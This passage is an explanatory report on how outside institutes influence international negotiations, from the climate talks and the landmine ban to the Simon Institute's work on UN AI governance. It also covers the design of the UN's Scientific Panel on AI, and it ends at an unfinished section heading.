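Institutes mostly talk to governments that want to talk to them, and those governments often share their aims already. A match between an institute's paper and an adopted text is therefore weak evidence of influence. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) point out in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* that an outcome can suit an organisation that did nothing to bring it about. An organisation can also have influence that leaves no trace in the final text, for example by persuading governments to drop a harmful sentence.

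Much of the advice is also private, and diplomats have some reason to keep it so, since other delegations might ask who is really negotiating. Institutes need successes to show funders, but one that boasts of writing a country's amendment may not hear from that country again. Some groups also play down their part to avoid provoking opponents.

Evaluators often measure a programme's effect by comparing many people or places that received it with many that did not. That rarely works for advice to negotiators, because there is only one Global Digital Compact and nobody can rerun the talks without the institutes. *What can we learn from qualitative impact evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, 2025) instead examines qualitative evaluations of lobbying and advocacy, which reconstruct how a particular decision came about.

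*Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, published by IIED, a development research institute in London, gives an example from Uganda. The Uganda Wildlife Authority increased a fee after a network had suggested it. But the authority had also become worried about illegal activity in a wildlife park, which the network's research had linked to discontent over the sharing of revenue. The network therefore contributed to the decision, though its recommendation alone did not decide the matter.

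### A test in four questions

In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, the political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell (2001) developed a method for judging claims of NGO influence in international negotiations. They count influence only where an NGO intentionally passes information to negotiators and the negotiators then behave differently. They were responding to research that took NGO influence for granted and often confused it with access, activity or resources, a complaint that Andresen and Gulbrandsen repeat in their work on environmental groups. NGOs can be very active without achieving anything. Greenspan (2005), in *April 5 Reaction Paper for Emily*, a student's summary of the 2001 article, mentions NGOs that searched bins and copy machines at negotiations.

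The method starts with evidence of what the NGOs did and whether they got what they wanted. Researchers gather it from documents, interviews and their own observation, so that no single account settles the matter. They then trace the process step by step from the NGO's action to the governments' decision, and ask what would have happened if the NGO had stayed at home. Put as questions that anyone can ask of an institute's claim, this becomes:

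1. What did the institute do, when did it do it, and which negotiators received the result?
2. Did governments do something the institute had asked for, and had it asked before they decided?
3. What connects the request to the decision? Successive drafts and dated messages help, as does testimony from a negotiator who has no reason to flatter the institute.
4. What would the governments probably have done without it, given what they already wanted and who else was advising them?

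An institute can usually answer the first two questions from its own files. Answering the third requires an outside witness. Nobody can observe the answer to the fourth, but a government's position before it received the advice and similar negotiations without such advice both provide baselines for comparison.

Corell and Betsill tried the method on the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the UN convention on desertification (*A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, 2001). In 2008 they refined it by separating influence on the course of a negotiation from influence on its outcome. During the talks, a researcher looks for changes in how negotiators understand the issue, what is on the agenda, and what key states want. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) explains the resulting scale.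 Influence is low if an NGO tried to affect the talks but changed nothing, moderate if it changed something during them, and high if its work can also be linked to the outcome.

### What surveys and interviews find

Case studies tend to cover famous campaigns and seldom the hundreds of NGOs that went unnoticed, so Tallberg and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 900 NGOs between December 2011 and July 2012. Of the 423 that completed the questionnaire, 223 worked with the main UN bodies. The rest worked with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. The survey defined NGOs broadly, including research institutes, trade unions and business associations.

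Each NGO rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. It also reported how often it supplied expertise or information about the views of people affected, and how many opportunities it had to take part. At the UN, 45% gave themselves a 6 or higher. After allowing for staff size, alliances and public campaigning, Tallberg and colleagues estimated that an NGO that supplied information very often would rate itself about 2.3 points higher than one that supplied none. They also estimated that an NGO with many opportunities to take part would rate itself higher than one with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 at the regional organisations.

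Access was the only factor that mattered in all five organisations. Information had a direct effect at the UN. At UNEP it helped mainly by getting NGOs access, and in the regional bodies it made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect this is because NGOs in those bodies work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control. Neither staff numbers nor public campaigns had a clear effect at the UN, and the result on staff numbers is encouraging for small institutes. In 19 interviews, government and UN officials mostly agreed, and a French representative said that a message must "fit into the diplomatic process".

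NGOs may be poor judges of their own importance. The researchers checked whether NGOs that depend on membership fees, and so might want to impress their members, rated themselves higher than others did, and found that they did not. But that test compares NGOs with one another, so it would miss exaggeration common to all of them. An NGO that works hard at supplying information may also rate itself as influential because it believes that the work is effective. The cause could also run the other way, with officials giving access to groups that are already influential. The model leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

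Other research has found little effect. Tallberg and colleagues themselves cite *Inclusion Without Influence?*, a 2007 study of European trade policy by Andreas Dür and Dirk de Bièvre, as evidence that access may bring few results. International bodies have opened up a great deal since 1950, as Tallberg and three co-authors showed in a 2013 book covering almost 300 of them, but greater access does not guarantee influence.

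Lobbyists for environmental groups usually had little influence at the climate talks from 2009 to 2011, according to Rietig's *Public pressure versus lobbying* (2011), which draws on 28 interviews with government delegates and 11 with environmental campaigners. The lobbyists could hand draft text to delegates in the corridor, but were absent from the small groups where governments bargained. The paper concludes that campaigners did better with large, peaceful demonstrations that the media covered favourably. This conflicts with the survey, in which public campaigning made no difference at the UN. The most likely explanation is that the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 was front-page news and drew heads of government who faced elections, while most UN negotiations, including those on AI so far, attract no crowds.

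### Advice has to come early

Researchers and think tanks fared better than campaigners in the climate talks, but only for part of the time. Rietig's study of academics interviewed 21 government delegates and estimated how far outside experts could shape positions at each stage of the 2009 negotiations. These are the estimates for three groups of countries:

| Stage | European Union | Small island states | Least developed countries |
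|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | High | High | High |
| Consultation and training | High | High | High |
| Forming the national position | Medium | High | High |
| Forming the bloc's position | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Changing a national position during the talks | None | Low | Low |
| Final meeting of ministers and leaders | None | None | None |

An Irish delegate said that European ministries wanted advice just after the previous year's conference, when they were working out what to ask for next. Once the EU had agreed a common position, its members could hardly change their positions. Poorer countries stayed open to advice for longer because their ministries had fewer specialists. Academics trained these countries' delegates, and some of the academics later joined the delegations of countries such as Bangladesh and Gambia as advisers or negotiators.

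Joining a delegation could give an expert very direct influence on negotiations. One member of Japan's team, who worked for a research NGO, told Rietig that when the expert made a proposal, the chair of a negotiating group would ask how to word it.

These ratings are rough because the column for island states rests on three interviews, and Rietig attended the talks as a representative of the research organisations whose influence the study measures. The bottom row is easier to believe. At Copenhagen, heads of state discarded the text that diplomats had spent two years preparing, and a small group of countries wrote a short accord instead. Experts therefore lost any wording they had managed to get into the earlier text.

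### The island states' lawyers

The Alliance of Small Island States formed in 1990, as governments prepared to negotiate the first climate convention. Rising seas threatened its members' land and, in a few cases, their entire countries, but many could send only one or two delegates to the talks. The Alliance had no staff to make up the shortfall. It still has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter, according to *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (2025).

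The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), a non-profit group of lawyers in London, provided some of the missing expertise and advised the Alliance from its early years. Its lawyers explained drafts, proposed wording and sat on island delegations, which gave them access to meetings closed to observers. In 1997 the foreign-policy writer Jessica Mathews wrote that Vanuatu had handed its delegation to a London group with expertise in international law, evidently FIELD, and that this had made the islands a serious force in the talks.

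In September 1994, Trinidad and Tobago, acting for the Alliance, submitted a draft protocol that FIELD's lawyers had helped to write. It would have required industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. No other government had yet proposed a complete protocol, so the islands' text was an early reference point for everyone else. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. It set binding targets for industrialised countries, as the islands had wanted, but the average cut was only about 5%, and the deadline was 2012.

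FIELD does well on the first and third questions, because its lawyers helped to write a text that governments then submitted under their own names. The outcome matched that text only in part. Without the lawyers' help, the islands would still have demanded deep cuts, because the sea was rising, but they would probably not have had a complete legal text ready three years before Kyoto. FIELD therefore seems to have influenced what governments discussed, but to have had almost no effect on the size of the cuts, which depended on what the United States, Japan and the European Union would accept.

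Judgements of influence can also depend on when they are made. In 1991, Vanuatu proposed on the Alliance's behalf that industrialised countries should pay into an insurance pool for islands damaged by rising seas. Governments set the idea aside, and a year later it would have looked like a failure. In 2022 they agreed to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change. Thirty years of storms, research and campaigning separated the proposal from that agreement, so nobody can say how much the original drafters contributed to it.

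Island states still rely on outside lawyers. *Legal Response International*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's account of its volunteer work, describes round-the-clock legal support for climate-vulnerable countries during the annual conferences. Unlike FIELD in the early 1990s, volunteers who answer questions during a conference arrive after most national positions are settled. By Rietig's estimates, they can help a delegation understand a draft but will seldom change what it wants.

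### Independent Diplomat and the Marshall Islands

Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, founded Independent Diplomat in 2004 as a non-profit that advises governments and political movements with little diplomatic capacity of their own. One of its longest partnerships is with the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of roughly 40,000 people. Independent Diplomat's *Tackling Climate Change* covers more than fifteen years of this work. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, the Marshall Islands brought together a group of countries called the High Ambition Coalition. The paper's largest claim is that Independent Diplomat worked with the Marshall Islands to create this coalition, which "helped deliver" two parts of the Paris Agreement: the 1.5°C temperature goal and the duty to submit better emissions targets every five years.

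There is good evidence that Independent Diplomat participated. The High Ambition Coalition confirms on its website that the Marshall Islands convenes it with Independent Diplomat's support. However, Independent Diplomat also coordinates the coalition's work, so the coalition's website and Independent Diplomat's are not really separate sources. The Paris Agreement matches the coalition's aims fairly closely, although governments promised only to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C.

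The causal path is harder to see, because Independent Diplomat does not point to a particular draft or meeting that changed a government's mind. Other people also have strong claims to the credit. The Marshall Islands Journal's *Climate ‘state of play’* describes an event in Bonn where people who had helped to shape the agreement praised Tony deBrum, the Marshallese minister who founded the coalition and led other ministers arm in arm into the final session. The High Ambition Coalition's *Open Letter to President Lula* credits Brazil's decision to join with swinging momentum behind the goal. The letter was an appeal to Brazil's president at a climate summit in Belém, so it probably flatters Brazil a little, but the goal would probably not have survived if large countries had opposed it to the end. Island states had also been demanding 1.5°C since before Copenhagen, so the goal did not come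 from an adviser.

All these accounts can be partly true. A minister with a tiny staff needs someone to arrange meetings and track what each country has agreed to. The best evidence that Independent Diplomat matters may be what happened after Paris. The coalition might have faded when DeBrum died in 2017 if it had depended only on his charm. But the Marshall Islands still convenes it with Independent Diplomat's help, and has since taken up adaptation finance and shipping emissions.

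### The landmine ban

FIELD and Independent Diplomat worked for governments, mostly out of public view. In the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, NGOs worked publicly alongside governments. Tallberg and colleagues list this campaign among the most frequently cited examples of NGO influence.

Governments first tried to deal with these mines in UN arms talks that operated by consensus, which produced new restrictions in May 1996 but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other delegations at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. A core group that included Austria, Norway, South Africa and Canada then ran the negotiation outside the UN, and Austria wrote the drafts. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded by six NGOs in 1992, worked closely with the group and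 had a seat, but no vote, at the final talks in Oslo. The Oslo conference refused a US request for an exception for mines in Korea. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

The case for NGO influence is stronger here than in either climate example. The campaigners had demanded a total ban for years before Axworthy offered one, they were in the room when governments agreed the text, and the text contained what they had asked for. Without them, governments would probably have stopped at the restrictions of 1996. Axworthy's gamble also mattered, because the campaigners might otherwise have spent another decade at consensus talks where any large military power could block a ban. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have considered leaving those same talks for a similar reason.

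The treaty changed its members' behaviour. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined, and Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving so that they could mine their borders against Russia if they chose to. The core group got its text quickly by going ahead without the major military powers, but their absence is also the treaty's main weakness.

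### What recurs, and where AI differs

*NGO Diplomacy* (Betsill and Corell, 2008) compares several environmental negotiations and lists conditions that help explain why NGOs succeed in some talks and fail in others. They include a coordinated strategy, access, overlap between institutions, and alliances with key states. Alliances mattered most in the three cases here. In each, a government wanted the result enough to put its name and reputation behind it. Outsiders helped with wording and contacts, and kept working on the issue for years.

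An institute working on AI would struggle to match the evidence those outsiders had. Surgeons and mine-clearance workers could count the injured, and FIELD's lawyers could cite published climate science. In AI, a few companies hold most of the evidence. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about who could help to govern AI. The experts trusted researchers and civil society most but thought these groups had too little power to shape the results. They trusted companies least, although companies had the technical knowledge.

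The survey of NGOs suggests that good information brings influence at the UN. An institute that knows a model mainly from the developer's published report has less to offer than FIELD did, and the developer can brief ministers itself. The institute may still know more than any company about how the General Assembly works and what other delegations will accept. Ebner and colleagues think that governments are most likely to cooperate soon on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared categories of risk, because none of these requires revealing sensitive technical details. Institutes probably have their best chance of influence on the same subjects.

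Leaving out the most powerful countries would also weaken an AI agreement more than it weakened the landmine treaty. A country that joined the landmine treaty could clear its own fields regardless of what Russia did, but an agreement on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the relevant computing power. Small states could still agree among themselves on how to buy AI systems or report incidents, but they could not decide how companies in California train their models.

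In one respect, governments are easier to influence on AI than they were on climate change in 2009, because many have no settled position on it and Rietig found that experts have most influence before a position forms. But this also makes the fourth question harder to answer, because a researcher has no earlier position to compare with the new one. The answer to the second question is also weaker evidence of influence, because the Co-Chairs of the Global Dialogue write its summary themselves. An institute that finds its phrase there may have persuaded only those two ambassadors.

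## How has one institute, the Simon Institute in Geneva, worked?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a policy institute in Geneva that teaches diplomats about frontier AI, comments on UN drafts and brings officials together with researchers. Other institutes do similar work, but the Simon Institute's founders also explained publicly why they chose their methods, what a dinner for diplomats cost and which funders had turned them down. They wrote mainly for possible donors and colleagues, some of whom replied with objections.

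### Origins

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded Effective Altruism Geneva, a local branch of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. They spent three years leading a working group there on improving policymaking. In 2021 they announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that they were turning this work into an institute. They named it after Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist who studied how organisations make decisions and did early work on AI.

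Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. For the institute, this meant persuading governments to give weight to future generations and, above all, to reduce existential risks, threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

The founders put "longterm" in the name partly to attract allies and partly to remind themselves not to drift towards projects that had little to do with their values. They gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show first signs of impact, when the board would decide whether they had succeeded. The Simon Institute's list of its first board included the director of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects researchers with international organisations; the executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential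 Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and Igor Linkov, a scientist at the US Army Corps of Engineers. All three connections also appear in the institute's account of its first year.

### Why the founders wanted to be insiders first

Seifert and Stauffer distinguished insiders, who work with officials inside policy networks, from outsiders, who campaign in public. They preferred the insider route and cited research, much of it American, in which an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions predicted success but the size of a campaign's budget did not. This evidence only partly supports their preference, because public campaigners can have connections too. The survey of NGOs by Tallberg and colleagues, in which public campaigns had no clear effect at the UN, is more relevant.

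The founders' practical concern was that they could not control how policymakers would respond to a public campaign. When public pressure mounts, they wrote, policymakers want to be seen to act and will often do whatever looks best at that moment. A campaign is therefore useful once somebody has worked out a proposal that needs only public pressure to be adopted, and risky before then. They also doubted that two people could handle the reaction if they announced themselves in a newspaper instead of on a forum of sympathetic readers. So they planned to start with small tests among officials they knew, and to earn trust before they recommended anything in public.

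One reader of the announcement objected that an institute that spent years building contacts might miss short-lived opportunities. The founders replied that longtermists had no finished policies to lobby for, and that if a catastrophe was coming very soon, a new institute could do little except help better-placed people coordinate. They expected most of their own effect to come 5 to 20 years later, in 2026 at the earliest.

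The reader also suggested that marches and public advocacy had themselves created opportunities, on climate change and in the civil rights movement. The founders answered that public attention is "a carrot that grows legs", because it can run off in its own direction and make it harder to change course after learning something new. The landmine campaign fits their rule quite well, since its members had a precise demand, a total ban, before they sought a mass audience. But it is hard to know when a proposal is ready, since cautious people can always find a reason to refine it for another year.

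Another objection was that voters matter even at the UN, because delegates answer to governments and many governments answer to voters. The founders had said that they dealt mostly with international civil servants, who have no constituents to mobilise, but civil servants don't adopt resolutions. An institute trusted by the UN's staff but unknown in capitals will face the same limit as the climate experts did in 2009, when governments had already fixed their delegates' instructions.

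The two sides agreed that longtermists should not all do the same thing. Some groups could prepare for opportunities in the next year or two while the Simon Institute prepared for later ones.

### The first year in numbers

In 2022 the Simon Institute published a review of its first twelve months. In that time, the institute received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000), ran 18 events, published 14 texts and built a database of 270 key contacts. Its sessions drew 504 attendees. Only Seifert worked there full-time. Stauffer could give it at most 60% of a working week because the University of Geneva paid his salary. A contractor had just joined them.

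The institute worked less closely with diplomats than its count of events suggests. Of the ten talks listed, at least nine were for universities, research centres or groups in or near the effective altruism movement, such as Effective Altruism Norway. The pandemic explains some of this. UN meetings moved online, and the institute's long in-person workshops did not fit the shorter slots. It had also developed a three-hour exercise on pandemic preparedness, but found that many diplomats would have needed security clearance, as well as the time, to take part.

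In November 2021, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, met in Geneva. A biosecurity group from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had asked the Simon Institute for help with its visit. The Simon Institute gave the group practical advice and arranged meals with young diplomats, senior members of important delegations and officials from international organisations. The main dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A grantmaker who funds biosecurity work from a longtermist point of view said afterwards that they would have paid about $50,000 for it.

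On those numbers, the dinner was worth seven or eight times its cost. But the $50,000 is one unnamed, sympathetic funder's estimate of what the contacts were worth, and it doesn't measure any change in what the delegations said or did about biological weapons. The researchers may well have gained more from the evening than the diplomats, since the institute describes the benefit mainly as inside information and introductions for the visiting researchers.

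The other main example was a two-day online workshop with CSER for about thirty people, half researchers and half officials who deal with disasters or disarmament. The CSER researcher in charge told the institute that its help had been instrumental in designing the workshop. She was well placed to judge, but her testimony isn't fully independent, because her centre's executive director was on the institute's first board. The institute also reported that the workshop had led the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council to express interest in understanding global catastrophic risks better.

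The institute asked what would have happened without it, which is the hardest of the four questions that Betsill and Corell's work suggests. It warned readers that its answers were "at best, educated guesses" and did not deserve much confidence. This warning was justified, because the evidence came from partners, funders and participants, and the institute chose which of them to quote. The review also ended with an appeal for money, which gave the institute a reason to emphasise the dinners that went well. These problems don't make the figures false, but a better estimate would need someone outside the institute to ask the delegations, preferably a year later, whether the dinners had led to anything.

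A reader invited to give blunt criticism went further and questioned whether the UN mattered at all, citing New START, an arms treaty that the United States and Russia had negotiated outside the UN, and the tiny budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute did almost everything with partners, so the reader could not tell how much of any result to credit to it. The reader also called a UN office's expression of interest "extremely non-committal", and wanted an estimate of how much $4 million for the institute would improve the UN's plans and how much other money those plans would then affect.

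The institute thanked the critic but wrote that a full answer was not the best use of its time, and that it now had about two years of funding. The critic later decided that the standard had been in some sense "inhuman" for people trying to run an organisation. The question about credit is still as hard to answer as it was in 2022, but the institute has since done better than the critic expected on one point, by writing a report with the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction about hazards that could escalate.

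### What it learned about money and language

Raising money was harder than the founders had expected. They sent six proposals worth about $600,000 to EA Funds, a group of funds that supports effective altruist projects, and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, rejected an application without comment. A third funder, Founders Pledge, called the institute promising but wanted a longer track record.

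According to the institute, funders worried that two newcomers with ambitious public plans might do damage, for example by discrediting ideas that others would later want to bring to governments. They also considered an organisation riskier than two individuals, because it is harder to close if it fails. But the founders needed an organisation, since UN officials expect to deal with one. EA Funds paid for a minimal version as a trial. As a condition, the founders agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022, so one group of donors had a say in how fast the institute could grow during that time.

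The lesson about language is probably more useful to other institutes. Researchers found some of the institute's wording too imprecise technically, while officials found some of it too theoretical. Talk of extinction put off officials who wanted to discuss progress. Proposed remedies often sounded like faith in technology to people who think of a good future as living within the planet's limits. Some officials asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much already happening seemed dangerous. COVID-19 helped because everyone had lived through it and could imagine something worse. Different parts of the UN also describe their work in different terms, such as security, development, sustainability or human rights, and the institute concluded it had to adapt to each.

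The institute saw that its choice of framings could cause confusion, and said that it must be open about them with all sides. The framings vary widely across its public descriptions. A donor page at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, describes the institute as working to "mitigate global catastrophic risks". Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile for people who follow digital policy, begins its account of the institute's beliefs with human ingenuity, the Sustainable Development Goals and the climate, before turning to misinformation, bias, rogue AI systems and loss of human control.

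A diplomat who read only the second page would still learn about the fear of losing control of AI, and could find the rest in a few minutes. The institute is therefore translating its concerns for diplomats rather than concealing them. An institute might be concealing its concerns if it taught a course on AI for development while secretly hoping that participants would leave worried about extinction.

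### The turn to AI

In 2022 the institute still worked on catastrophic risks in general. It thought this broad focus suited the way diplomats talk and kept it from looking partisan. Its main opportunity was *Our Common Agenda*, the plan for reforming international cooperation that Secretary-General Guterres had published in 2021. The institute judged 17 of the plan's 69 proposals relevant to longtermist goals, and his office asked it to contribute. One of the 69 proposals was for a Global Digital Compact.

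The institute then held three workshops in six months on "future-proofing the UN", for academics, national delegates, companies, civil society groups and UN staff. They identified AI governance as an important subject for the Compact. Before writing anything, the institute read what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023 and looked for what was missing. The result was the Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. The paper made four recommendations:

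- The UN should build up its own expertise, with scholarships that send specialists from poorer countries to leading AI centres.
- Governments should coordinate independent audits of advanced AI through a forum like one that nuclear regulators have at the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Countries and companies should report AI incidents to common standards, and the law should protect employees who speak out.
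- Standards bodies should write safety standards that work together even where national rules differ.

The Simon Institute argued that present harms, such as bias and surveillance, and future ones, such as loss of human control, both arise because developers are not accountable and nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. This is good diplomacy, since it gives people with different fears a reason to support the same text. But it overstates how much these harms have in common, because a government that tracks its critics with facial recognition may understand its system perfectly well.

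The paper also shows that explaining technical work to diplomats can introduce errors. It wrongly described Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" as a set of hard-coded rules. The company trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, which the model can still break. A diplomat who relied on the paper would have thought the method more dependable than it is.

None of the four recommendations was for the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue that the Compact later promised. This shows that an early submission can be far from what governments end up discussing. It is weak evidence about the institute's influence, because the institute kept commenting on successive drafts during the negotiation.

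According to Digital Watch, the institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023. At about the same time, it began making its own policy recommendations. In its first-year review, it had written that it made none and only helped subject experts put theirs forward, because longtermists still lacked proposals they could rely on. The submission on foundation models was an early departure from that rule. By 2025 the institute was recommending designs for both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

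Yet *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an announcement for an event near San Francisco, praises the institute for its "neutral facilitation" of processes such as the Compact. An organisation can chair a discussion fairly and still have opinions about the outcome, but the diplomats taking part need to know whether it is acting as a facilitator or promoting its own views at a given meeting.

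### Briefings, courses and negotiation workshops

Digital Watch's 2025 profile gives the best overview of the institute's teaching, though it reads like the institute's own account of itself. The institute ran a three-part series on AI governance for permanent missions in Geneva and gave training courses in English and French to missions in New York. Offering French helps because many African delegations work in it and would otherwise have to learn a technical subject in their second or third language.

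The institute also held narrower sessions. It showed diplomats live demonstrations of what AI systems could do, and it gave briefings on compute governance (rules about access to the chips that AI needs) and benefit-sharing (ways for countries without AI companies to gain from the technology).

It also held workshops to support the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, and wrote a report on how governments might structure the two bodies. Unlike people taking a course, delegates at these workshops have a decision to make, so they need the information in time to use it. For example, they need to know how to choose an expert panel's members before they finish negotiating the paragraph on appointments. For countries without a settled position on AI, the help also came at the stage when Rietig found advice most effective.

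These workshops also gave the institute more opportunity to influence delegates, because whoever explains the options for a panel decides which ones to list. The institute was recommending its own designs that same year, so a delegate could reasonably have asked it for the case against its preferred design, or asked a second institute. For policy actors who want more than a workshop, the institute gives private, individual advice.

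The founders' focus on connections seems to have helped in one visible way. In 2021, Stauffer and Seifert were explaining to a forum why anyone should engage with them. Stauffer has since written about the future of the AI summits with 29 co-authors, including Velasco, Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind. The World Economic Forum's page *Maxime Stauffer* lists him as the institute's chief executive.

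### Who has paid for it

Some of the institute's early money came from two Swiss sources. The government's international law division signed an agreement to provide CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk that Linkov, the board member, would lead. A collaboration with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface brought CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise. The Interface's director was on the institute's first board, and Stauffer had worked at the Interface. Such ties are unsurprising in a small field in one city, but they mean that the early grants are as much evidence of the founders' connections as of what strangers thought of their work.

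Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. With the grant from EA Funds, the funding listed in the review adds up to roughly CHF 190,000, more than the CHF 144,000 the institute said it had received. The most likely explanation is that it had signed some agreements but not yet received the money.

Larger grants followed within months. By July 2022, the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had earlier declined to fund it, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. The largest grant was $1,461,194 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which listed it under risks from advanced AI.

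Tallinn has continued to fund the institute through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $364,000 for the institute, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $400,000. The 2025 round also recommended $336,000 for The Future Society and $311,000 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative.

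| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss government | CHF 50,000 | First year |
| Geneva Science-Policy Interface | CHF 30,000 | First year |
| EA Funds | $46,000 | First year |
| Future Fund | $820,000 | By July 2022 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $380,000 | By July 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 | Two years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $364,000 | 2024 round |
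| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | 2025 round |

The Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn account for about $3.4 million of this, about forty times the value of the two Swiss agreements. In 2022 the founders had asked for about $4.3 million to build a team that could follow the UN's plans until 2025, and they came fairly close to raising it. The table doesn't show a yearly budget, because the grants cover different periods and smaller gifts are missing. The last two figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some of its recommendations never become grants.

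Nearly all the large grants were for general support, which leaves the institute free to choose its own projects. This is valuable in UN work because a negotiation can start at short notice, when a grant tied to last year's plan would be of little use. General support also makes it hard for a diplomat to trace a course to a particular donor.

### What an outsider can check

The institute's funding is the easiest thing to check, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their own figures. A later version of the EA Forum page also links to the institute's lifetime fundraising history. To check its written advice, anyone can compare the 2023 submission with the Compact, or ask the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction how it came to share a report with a new institute.

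The teaching could be checked with some effort, by asking missions whether they sent someone to a course in New York and asking those who went, who may remember whether it helped. The claim that diplomats respect the institute for its neutrality would also need to be checked with diplomats, since it comes from an event advertisement that quotes none. The 270 contacts are harder for outsiders to check because they are listed in a private database, and the value of the dinner depends on a grantmaker the institute has not named.

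The institute's private advice is the hardest part of its work to check, and by the founders' own reasoning it should matter most. In 2022 the institute admitted that outsiders had trouble judging whether its approach worked, and promised to publish more about its thinking. A researcher could learn more by interviewing delegates, as Rietig did at the climate talks. It would be useful to compare missions that took the institute's workshops on the Panel with similar missions that did not, looking at what each asked for before and after the workshops.

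## Did institutes shape the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue?

The Simon Institute was one of many organisations that advised governments in 2025 while they designed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The talks took eight months. The UN has published most of the drafts, and several organisations have published their requests. Together, these documents suggest that institutes had only a modest influence. Governments rejected the institutes' most distinctive proposals, and where the final text matches a request, governments usually had their own reasons for wanting the same thing.

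### Where the idea came from

Most early proposals followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess climate research and governments approve the summaries. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI along similar lines. Three months later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues set out principles for a panel to assess the evidence on AI safety in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*.

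That second proposal came from seven people, including the heads of two policy institutes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jason Matheny of RAND. The group also included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection. Institutes can therefore claim to have proposed a panel before governments agreed to one, but so can AI companies. UN officials also had little need for outsiders to suggest copying the IPCC, which had existed since 1988.

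The Panel more likely came from the Advisory Body's interim report, which had made a similar recommendation, than from its final report of September 2024. Drafts of the Global Digital Compact already included the Panel in August 2024, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the Washington policy institute AEI, traces both the Panel and the Dialogue to the final report.

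The paper by Pouget and colleagues came out of a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment held in July 2024. Its 24 authors, who included Seifert and Stauffer of the Simon Institute, did not all agree with every point, according to a note. They argued that no single body could do the whole job. A report that every government helps to write carries political weight, but it is slow to produce, and governments may weaken the parts they dislike. Independent scientists can work faster and in more depth, but governments find it easier to ignore them.

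Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. Scientists would write the UN's report with help from governments, over a cycle of several years, and would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Outside the UN, independent scientists would report at least once a year, only on the risks of the most advanced systems. They would build on a report led by Yoshua Bengio, which Britain had commissioned in 2023.

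The model for the UN's report was again the IPCC, where representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line and the whole process usually takes five to seven years. The paper also considered the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply that committee with data and comment on its drafts, but they do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought such light involvement would work less well for AI than for radiation, where the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

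A year later, the General Assembly chose a design much closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC. The Panel's members publish a report every year without asking governments to approve it. Governments did follow the advice to cover AI's benefits, but most would have insisted on that anyway.

### The negotiation, draft by draft

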